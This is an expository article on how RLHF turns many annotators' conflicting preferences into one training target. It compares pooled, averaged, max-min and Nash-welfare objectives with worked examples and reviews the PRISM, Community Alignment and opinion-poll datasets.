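# Pooled, averaged, max-min and Nash-welfare training compared on demographically diverse preference data

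## Background: how many people's choices become one model

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good responses. In the last stage of training, developers adjust the model to fit people's judgements of its own responses, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people called annotators choose between responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

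Annotators disagree partly because some are careless and partly because they have different, stable preferences. One may want a frank answer to a question about religion, for example, while another wants a guarded one. To train a single model, the developer needs a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one training target. Economists and political scientists study this kind of problem as social choice. In standard RLHF, nobody deliberately chooses that procedure. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one reward to conflicting judgements already aggregates preferences, even though it looks like ordinary statistical estimation.

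### From comparisons to a reward

For each comparison, the model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks the best one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, annotators picked the best of four responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, they ranked four to nine. A ranking breaks down into pairs (six for four responses, thirty-six for nine), and most of the theory deals with pairs.

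An annotator who sees the same pair twice may choose differently the second time, above all when the two responses are about equally good. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, puts this into a formula. Let $r_i(y)$ be the reward that annotator $i$ gets from response $y$, a number for how much he or she values it. The probability that $i$ picks $y$ over $y'$ is then

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_i(y) - r_i(y')\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

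Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this form with rewards between 0 and 1. The annotator's choice precision, $\beta$, measures how reliably he or she picks the response with the higher reward. If one response's reward is 0.3 higher than the other's, the annotator picks it 57 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 82 percent when $\beta$ is 5, and more than 99 percent when $\beta$ is 20. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change the choice probabilities.

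A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and gives back one number. Developers usually make it out of the language model itself, by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single score. They then adjust the network until its scores account for the recorded choices as well as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

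where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the response that the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one that he or she passed over. If the network scores the chosen response 1.5 points higher, that comparison adds 0.20 to the total. If it scores the chosen response 1.5 points lower, the comparison adds 1.70, so the largest corrections come from the choices that the current scores get wrong. No $\beta$ appears, because the fitted scores absorb it.

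The formula also ignores who the annotators are and counts each comparison once. The result is the reward of a "mythical" user, as Gölz and colleagues call it, whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices put together. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for this averaging. If a group supplies 60 percent of the comparisons, its choice probabilities make up 60 percent of the mixture that the reward model has to match.

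### From a reward to a policy

A policy, written $\pi$, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that already writes competent responses, and looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty for straying. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the starting one and is zero when the two are the same; $\lambda$ sets the price of each unit of movement. The reason for the penalty is that a reward model has learned from certain kinds of responses, and its scores are worth little far away from them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this reason and add another: without the penalty the policy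 may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. (They write $\beta$ for the penalty's strength, so anyone who moves between papers has to check which $\beta$ is meant.)

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.665, 0.570 and 0.475. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 65, 25 and 10 percent. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, the top response gets 99 percent, even though its lead in reward is modest. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

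Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A response's implicit reward is the penalty strength times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting policy. DPO aims at the same optimum as the two-step procedure, so using it on everybody's comparisons is still pooled training.

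### Four objectives

The alternatives to pooling keep a record of who made each comparison, or recover groups from the pattern of choices, and estimate a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$. A group can be a country, an age bracket, a cluster of people who choose alike, or one person. Under a policy $\pi$ each group has a welfare, $V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_g(x,y)]$, which is the average reward that the policy's responses bring it. Each group also has a weight $w_g$, and the weights add up to 1. With $K(\pi)$ as shorthand for the penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, pooled training solves

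$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_{\text{pool}}(x,y)\,] - K(\pi),$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the single reward that best fits all the comparisons at once.

The average-reward objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - K(\pi).$$

Averaged training resembles pooled training, but it averages the groups' rewards after they have been estimated, whereas pooling averages choice probabilities before estimating a reward. A gain of 0.1 counts the same for a group whose reward was 0.1 as for an equally large group whose reward was 0.8.

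The max-min objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g V_g(\pi) - K(\pi).$$

The max-min objective has no group weights. The worst-off group determines the outcome, whatever its size, until another group falls below it. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this objective for language models on the egalitarian ground that a society should raise the welfare of whoever has least.

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' rewards instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

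$$\max_\pi \; \prod_g V_g(\pi)^{w_g} - K(\pi).$$

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' scores together, so a group's gain counts in proportion to its starting score. Raising a group from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the product by the same factor as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90. Small improvements for a badly served group therefore have a large effect, though a small weight reduces it. The idea comes from John Nash's work on bargaining between two people, and the weighted version dates from the 1970s, as *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* (2024) recounts. In bargaining, zero is what each side is left with if the talks fail, and *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) sets up the problem this way. Language-model training has no natural equivalent, so somebody has to choose the zero.

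Nash's name also appears in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which is a different thing. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The "Nash" in this name is the Nash equilibrium, the point in a game at which neither player gains by changing strategy. NLHF multiplies no welfares together and needs neither groups nor a zero point. The "min" in the formula is not the max-min objective either, since it runs over rival policies and not over groups of people.

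### A worked example

In this example, three groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of a population, and a model can give one of three responses to a prompt. The rewards below are invented, and the example leaves out the penalty.

| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Population-weighted average | Nash welfare | Lowest reward | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
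| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | **0.665** | 0.529 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.570 | **0.560** | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.474 | **0.40** | 0.45 |

The population-weighted average picks A, which the majority likes a lot and the smallest group strongly dislikes. Nash welfare picks B. The max-min objective picks C, which leaves the largest group 0.4 worse off than under A and a group one-sixth its size 0.35 better off. Advocates of the different rules disagree about whether that is a good trade.

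These results assume that the model gives the same response every time. If it instead gives A about 43 percent of the time and B the rest, Nash welfare is slightly higher, at 0.575. Mixing responses doesn't raise the max-min score here, because giving A or B any of the time lowers the reward of the worst-off group.

Pooling is missing from the table because its outcome depends on more than the rewards. Given unlimited data and the ability to score each response independently, a pooled reward model ranks responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues trace this result back through decades of work on voting and tournaments. If all three pairs come up equally often, the annotators mirror the population, and everyone has a choice precision of 5, then A wins 63 percent of its comparisons, B wins 51 percent and C wins 36 percent, so pooling picks A. If annotators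 instead always choose the response worth more to them, A wins 60 percent, but B wins 65 percent because nine people in ten prefer it to C. Pooling then picks B, even though the rewards are the same.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and Nash welfare also give different results in this example. A majority prefers A to B and A to C in both versions, so NLHF selects A, while Nash welfare favours B.

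The weighted average picked A, but the last column of the table shows that B wins when the average counts each group equally. The weights matter as much as the rule. Even reducing the largest group's weight from 60 to 40 percent, with the other two growing in proportion, would put B ahead of A in the weighted average, by 0.555 to 0.548. Under Nash welfare, A beats B once the largest group's weight passes about 65 percent. A report that one rule served minorities better than another therefore means little unless it includes the weights used in each.

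### What an empirical comparison has to fix

Anyone testing these rules on real data has to decide first what counts as a group. This choice affects max-min the most. Merging the two smaller groups in the example, and averaging their members' rewards, changes the max-min choice from C to B, because the low reward of the 10 percent is averaged into that of a larger group. The population-weighted average does not change. In real data, each annotator has a country, an age, a sex and a political outlook, and the group that does worst when annotators are divided one way may not show up when they are divided another way.

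Combining preferences also requires weighting the groups. Weights can match each group's share of the population, be equal across groups, or reflect who happened to annotate, which is the default under pooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers an unrepresentative group of contractors and concludes that a policy trained on their pooled labels follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Equal weights are not neutral either. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the average, max-min and Nash objectives, gives all parties equal weight and describes this as a normative choice.

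Researchers can get rewards by fitting them to each group's comparisons, asking people for ratings on a scale, or having a language model play the annotators. For their larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between responses according to written preferences. Such a test can show that an algorithm works when groups differ in a known way, but not how far real groups differ. To study that, researchers use collections such as PRISM and Community Alignment, which link comparisons to people in several countries. Rewards fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero, even when the comparisons come from real people, so researchers testing Nash welfare have to state which zero they used.

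Gölz and colleagues measure success by distortion, the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that a method achieves, and look for the population on which the method does worst. In the example, with population weights, this ratio is 1 for A, 1.17 for B and 1.40 for C. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare as the gain over a random choice between two responses, so a negative figure means that the model serves that person worse than chance. Others report the reward of the group that does worst. With accurate rewards and no penalty, no method can beat the average-reward objective on average reward or max-min on the minimum, so a comparison that uses only one of these measures has a predetermined winner. A more useful test reports every group's welfare under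 every rule, using comparisons held out of training.

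## The datasets: who was asked and what they were shown

To report how each rule treats each group, researchers need data that link every judgement to the person who made it. Much of the public preference data lacks this link, so developers can do little with the judgements except pool them. For example, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. These came from 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of them, but the released files do not show who made each choice.

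Researchers testing the other rules have mostly used four datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment contain people's judgements of model responses. GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA contain answers to opinion polls, which researchers have to convert into training data.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the paid-study website Prolific. Participants earned £9 an hour and took an average of 70 minutes to complete the task. The British and American samples were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but a match was guaranteed only for pools of at least 300 people. Some skew remained, and the researchers corrected part of it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues put the balanced British and American subsets at 473 people.

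For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues opened separate studies in 33 countries and spread the participant places evenly across regions, because Prolific's other workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. The 33 studies had at most about 900 participants in total, or 27 per country on average. That is little data for a reward model of, say, Chilean preferences, so anyone who divides PRISM by geography will probably have to use regions. The full sample is about 65 percent White, and more Western and educated than the world's population.

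Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and wishes for AI models. The researchers then asked each participant for six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own opening messages, saw up to four responses from different models in a pool of 21, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The researchers instructed all the models to keep to 50 words, which stopped people from simply rewarding length.

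After the opening turn, the conversation continued with whichever model had scored highest, and the participant rated two responses from that model at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses. An opening turn with four responses yields six pairs for training, while a later turn yields only one. About seven in ten of the rated turns are later turns, in which the two responses tend to be similar and have close scores.

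PRISM's ratings are its main attraction for measuring welfare. Kirk and colleagues chose them over simple choices because a researcher can always turn ratings into a ranking, but not the other way round. Ratings also show how strongly someone prefers one response to another. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating takes more effort and adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Suppose one participant gives two responses 90 and 70, and another gives them 55 and 50. Both rank the responses the same way, but the first participant's preference looks four times as strong, perhaps only because he or she uses more of the slider. Averaging raw scores would give the first participant more influence whether or not the preference is really stronger.

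PRISM's weakness is that each prompt has only one annotator, because participants chose their own topics and wrote their own prompts. Many raised the same subjects, such as abortion, gender identity and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but they asked different questions and saw different responses. If one group's average score is lower than another's, its members may rate more harshly, or they may have asked questions the models handle badly. Researchers can control for topic but not for the exact question.

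### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed Community Alignment partly to fill these gaps. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, for $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Annotators went through training and attention tests. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, whereas PRISM is almost entirely in English. The dataset includes subsets, 2,215 people in all, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each of the five countries. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative, since a nationally representative sample would also have to match the population on characteristics such as education and region.

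An annotator sees four candidate responses and picks the best. In the opening turn, a model instructed to represent diverse values writes three of them together, and the fourth is the default response from Meta's Llama. This method is a form of negatively correlated sampling, meant to give annotators a real choice between values. In PRISM, by contrast, the candidates came from different models that answered independently. Conversations run for two to four turns, and the annotator writes every prompt after the first.

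The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons. A "comparison" here means one occasion on which a person judged a set of responses, not one pair, since the same count gives PRISM 27,172, which is its number of judged turns. When an annotator picks the best of four responses, the choice shows that it beat the other three but not how those three rank against each other. It also doesn't show how strong the preference was, so an annotator who found one response slightly better and an annotator who found the other three offensive leave the same record.

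Some opening prompts come from the annotators and others from a fixed list. The fixed list makes it possible for several people to judge the same responses, and at least ten people judged the same four responses for each of 2,582 prompts. When these people disagree, it can't be because they asked different questions, but it could be because some were careless. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons, which helps distinguish careless choices from considered ones. For example, one annotator preferred a response for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. PRISM also has written feedback, but on whole conversations.

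Ten people are enough to show that opinion on an item is divided, but too few to show how opinion splits within each group. If half of the ten choose an answer, that share has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, even before dividing them by age or politics. Estimates for groups therefore have to combine many prompts. Fixed prompts also have a drawback, since people may apply different standards when judging answers to questions they did not ask, as Zhang and colleagues warn in a related survey.

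Community Alignment also has more judgements from each person. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, while the median in PRISM was 6 conversations and 19 judged turns. Wojtowicz and colleagues used Community Alignment's judgements to estimate a separate preference for each of 2,387 annotators. They scored every response on 15 interpretable features, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, with reward as a weighted sum of the features. The median annotator's 67 choices give between four and five observations per weight. PRISM's 19 turns would give little more than one, although an opening turn in PRISM carries more information than a single choice. The method depends on the features capturing what people care about, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

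### Two collections of opinion polls

GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA were originally built to check whose opinions a model's answers resemble. The people who answered the questions in these datasets were not judging a model.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of them and the World Values Survey the other 353. (Later users of the dataset count 2,554.) Most of the questions are about politics and policy or about particular regions and countries. For each question $q$, the dataset gives the share of respondents in country $c$ who chose option $o$:

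$$P_c(o \mid q) = \frac{n_{o,c \mid q}}{n_{c \mid q}},$$

where $n_{c \mid q}$ is the number of people in the country who answered and $n_{o,c \mid q}$ the number who chose that option. When pollsters asked people whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, 83 percent of respondents in Russia chose the economy, compared with 49 percent in Turkey and 41 percent in the United States.

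The Pew and World Values Survey samples are much better than those in PRISM or Community Alignment. Pew aims for nationally representative samples in which chance decides who takes part, and the World Values Survey requires a probability sample of at least 1,200 adults per country. But country shares combine everyone in a country into one group. The 41 percent of Americans who put the economy first are counted in a single American distribution, which a researcher can't divide by age or politics. Durmus and colleagues call this averaging a simplifying assumption and say it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

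OpinionQA covers one country, the United States, in more detail. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 with its American Trends Panel. Pew recruits the panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it gives tablets to some households without internet access so they can take part. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each poll. Santurkar and colleagues used the individual answers to calculate the share of each of 60 groups that gave each answer, applying Pew's weights to correct for people who are hard to reach. The groups are based on twelve traits, including religion, income, marital status and party. Each person belongs to one group per trait, so the groups overlap heavily.

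### From answer shares to rewards

A share is not a reward, and researchers have converted one into the other in two main ways.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, converted survey answer shares into pairwise comparisons. They used GlobalOpinionQA data from five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan), with 309 to 712 items per country. For each item, they made the country's most popular option the winning response and another option, chosen at random, the losing one. Methods such as DPO can train directly on these pairs.

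This conversion discards the size of the majority. A country that splits 51 to 49 produces the same training pair as one that splits 99 to 1, so in the first case almost half the population has no influence on the result. The method of Ramesh and colleagues also writes the group's identity into the prompt, so the model can learn one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. Training still has to trade off how well the model fits each country, but it never has to settle on one response for all of them, which is the problem the four objectives are meant to solve.

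Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep the whole distribution. Their model reads a survey question and outputs a percentage for each answer option, and each group's reward is the closeness of these percentages to the group's own. For OpinionQA, where most answers run along a scale, they measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Santurkar and colleagues had already used the same distance to compare models with the public. With $N$ answer options, their score is

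$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1},$$

so a perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible mismatch scores 0. The answers in GlobalOpinionQA often have no natural order, and there Srewa and colleagues use a measure that ignores order. In a second version of the task, the model ranks the options instead.

In an invented example, one group splits 80/10/10 across agree, neutral and disagree, and an equally large group splits 10/10/80. A model that copies the first group's percentages scores 1.00 with that group and 0.30 with the other. A model that outputs 45/10/45 scores 0.65 with both. Both models average 0.65, so an equal-weight average ranks them equally, while the max-min objective ranks the second higher. But 45/10/45 is the result of polling both groups together. The model is rewarded for predicting survey answers, and no one in either group has said they want a chatbot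 whose answers are split this way.

In GlobalOpinionQA, respondents in each country answered only some of the questions. Srewa and colleagues fill the gaps with PluralLLM, a small model that predicts a group's answer percentages from a few examples of its other answers. They use these predictions as the target in both training and evaluation. A high score therefore shows agreement with PluralLLM's predictions, and it shows agreement with real respondents only to the extent that those predictions are accurate.

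Both conversions assume that people want a model to give the answer they would give themselves. Zhang and colleagues object that these surveys don't measure how people want a model to behave. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong may still want an even-handed summary of the debate, and someone with no firm view may dislike being lectured. Their own survey of 15,000 people provides some evidence for the objection. Countries that differ on certain values in the World Values Survey did not differ on those values when people chose between everyday chatbot responses.

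The polls also provide little evidence of whether one group feels more strongly about a question than another. Every group's closeness score can reach 1 and cannot fall below 0, so all groups appear to have the same amount at stake in every question. The score gives Nash welfare the zero point it needs, but that zero comes from the distance formula, not from anything the respondents said.

Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating OpinionQA "as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", since matching a group's opinions can mean matching its prejudices. The polls are still useful for testing algorithms, because they record real disagreements rather than ones between groups a researcher has invented, and they cover many more countries than Community Alignment does. An experiment on them can show whether a rule raises the score of the group that the model fits worst, but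 not whether anyone in that group would like the resulting model better.

### What each dataset can support

Estimating a reward for each person requires many judgements from that person, and measuring disagreement requires several people to judge the same item. Measuring welfare without assuming a model of how people choose requires ratings.

| Dataset | A reward for each person | Disagreement on the same item | Welfare from people's own ratings |
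|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Weak: median of 19 judged turns | No: one person per prompt | Yes, but each person uses the scale differently |
| Community Alignment | Yes: median of 67 choices | Yes: 2,582 prompts with at least ten people | No: choices only |
| GlobalOpinionQA | No: country shares only | Between countries, on poll questions | No |
| OpinionQA | Opinions only, not preferences between responses | Between 60 US groups, on poll questions | No |

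Collecting more judgements per person may help less than the first column suggests. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict each annotator's own judgements of text. The models were more accurate for people who tended to agree with other annotators, but not significantly more accurate for people who had supplied more judgements. This is a correlation found in other data. If it also holds for these datasets, rewards are hardest to estimate for people with unusual preferences, whom max-min and Nash welfare are supposed to protect.

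## Serving the average person: pool the comparisons or average the rewards

Many researchers want a shared model to maximize people's average welfare, but they disagree about how to train it. Some would keep pooling everyone's comparisons, while others would average separately estimated rewards. They disagree over strength of feeling, because a comparison records which response someone picked but not how much the choice mattered. Pooling can therefore let a majority with weak preferences outvote a minority with strong ones.

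### A mild majority and a strong minority

In an invented example, 60 percent of people value one response at 0.55 and another at 0.50. The other 40 percent value the first at 0.10 and the second at 0.90. The average values are 0.37 and 0.66, so the second response is better for the average person. Whether pooled training picks it depends on people's choice precision, $\beta$.

| Choice precision | Majority members who pick the second | Minority members who pick the second | Everyone who picks the second | Second response's lead in the pooled reward, divided by $\beta$ |
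|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 69% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 44% | 98% | 66% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 38% | over 99% | 63% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 27% | over 99% | 56% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1% | over 99% | 40% | below zero |

At a precision of 1, members of the majority choose almost at random, because the two responses are nearly equal to them. The minority chooses more consistently, which reflects how strongly its members feel. At 100, a difference of 0.05 produces choices as consistent as a difference of 0.80 does, so the pooled data effectively count how many people prefer each response, and the first response wins. Pooling switches to the first response at a precision of about 32. Above that, it gives people an average of 0.37 when they could have had 0.66, a distortion of 1.78.

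The true average lead is 0.29. The last column shows that the pooled reward comes close to this at a precision of 1. At a precision of 5, pooling still ranks the responses correctly but understates the lead by more than half. A policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the size of a lead as well as its direction, so it would move towards the better response less than it should.

One argument for pooling is that when choices are noisy, the share of people who pick a response tracks its average reward fairly well. Nobody has to measure the strength of preferences directly. Pooling also works on data that don't record who made each choice. It fits one model to all the comparisons, whereas averaging rewards requires estimating many rewards from a few dozen choices each.

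### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

In the 18th century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that rewards candidates for placing well on many ballots, even if few voters put them first. The version that applies here is the average share of comparisons a response wins. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of choices between $y$ and $z$ that go to $y$, and let $D$ be the distribution that supplies the rival responses for a given prompt. The Borda count of $y$ is

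$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\,P(y \succ z)\,].$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that pooled reward models rank responses by this number. The fitting procedure stops improving when no small change to any response's score reduces the loss. Taking the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ and setting it to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\,] = B(y).$$

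The left side is the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts $y$ will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each response independently. Under the same assumptions, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses in the same order, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the issue.

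Borda counts favour responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note that one can see this as a virtue, since the winner tends to be a compromise that no group strongly objects to, or as a bias towards blandness. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the second view with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but pooling the comparisons ranks medium first. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a precision of 1, the medium summary wins only 50.3 percent of its comparisons against either rival, so a developer would need a great many comparisons to detect its lead.

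A more practical problem is that a response's Borda count depends, through the $D$ in the formula, on what other responses annotators saw, while its average reward does not. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of people judge three responses with average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2 percent of the candidates, pooling correctly ranks the second response above the first, but at 4 percent it ranks the first above the second. More data wouldn't fix this, because the quantity that pooling estimates has itself changed.

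Shirali and colleagues checked how often this happens with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They used each group's answers to estimate its reward for each option, then varied how often each option came up as a rival. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option changed for 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the probability between options was enough.

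One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When each option appeared equally often as a rival, the Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although it was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The poll answers are real, but the rewards come from a formula that treats each political group as a single person whose choices are partly random.

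### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average

A better statistical method can't fix pooling if it has only anonymous comparisons. In an invented population with a choice precision of 10, about 32 percent of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other 68 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A is far better on average, at 0.32 against 0.07 for B. But the minority's near-certain choices for A exactly balance the majority's weaker preference for B, so each response wins half the comparisons.

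If we swap the names of the two responses, B is far better, and the comparisons still split evenly. They would also split evenly if nobody preferred either response. An analyst who sees only the anonymous choices can't tell these populations apart, however many choices there are.

Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two responses, at least two types of people and any continuous model of how rewards produce choices, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward without some information about the annotators. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, which compresses strong preferences more than weak ones. If the curve were a straight line, averaging people's choice probabilities would also average their reward differences.

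Shirali and colleagues also defend the average as the right target. Comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking whatever those constants are. They take this to rule out max-min and Nash welfare for ordinary comparison data. They add that choosing a rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

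### What a little information about annotators buys

The smallest addition that helps is a link between two comparisons by the same person. Write $\Delta_u$ for the difference that a person of type $u$ sees between two responses, on a scale where choice precision is 1, and $\bar\Delta$ for its average over everyone. Pooling in effect assumes that the population's choice probability is $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the approximation:

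$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

The new term depends on how much people differ. Pairs of choices by the same person reveal this variance, but anonymous comparisons don't. Each person's two choices will tend to agree if people have stable and opposed preferences, but not if everyone is indifferent. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict these joint choices, use it to estimate the variance, and add the correction to DPO. They tested this in a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people. Ordinary DPO favoured a middle compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

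With more information, developers can recover the average exactly. Suppose one representative of every type judges each pair, and training uses only the pairs on which they all agree. For three equally common types, the odds that everyone picks $y$ over $y'$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } y)}{P(\text{all pick } y')} = e^{\Delta_1}\,e^{\Delta_2}\,e^{\Delta_3} = e^{3\bar\Delta}.$$

The average reward difference appears directly in the exponent, and DPO can learn it after a simple rescaling. However, this method discards every pair on which the types disagree. If each type is equally likely to pick either response, three types agree on one pair in four and ten types on one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that finds the right policy has to ignore all the pairs on which the types disagree.

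Shirali and colleagues tested the method on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 percent of test cases, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9 percent. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The gains are modest, and the experiment avoided the method's main drawback, which is that it discards pairs on which annotators disagree. The researchers redrew the three types' choices for every pair until they agreed, which with real annotators would mean collecting many extra judgements.

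For this reason, Shirali and colleagues suggest a less direct method as the practical option. A developer fits a separate reward model for each type, averages their scores, relabels the comparisons by the average, and runs ordinary DPO on the new labels. This method uses all the data, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and train a model for every type.

Averaging still has two problems. First, if the "types" are broad groups such as Republicans or Brazilians, fitting one reward to each group's comparisons is pooled training on a smaller scale, and a majority with mild preferences can still outvote a minority with strong ones. Fitting a reward to each person avoids this but leaves few choices per reward. Second, the size of fitted rewards depends on choice precision as well as strength of feeling. If two people have identical rewards but one chooses with a precision of 2 and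 the other with 10, the second person's fitted rewards are five times as large, and a plain average gives that person five times the influence. Averaging recovers strength of feeling only if people are about equally precise, or if someone has put their rewards on a common scale.

Comparing one reward model with several doesn't show whether averaging makes a better shared model than pooling does. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9 percent of their choices, and separate models for clusters of raters predicted 67.9 percent. The result supports personalisation, but each cluster had its own model, so none of the separate models had to serve all three groups.

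### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) is meant to estimate the average reward without knowing who made each comparison. This is impossible in general, so the method adds an assumption about how people differ.

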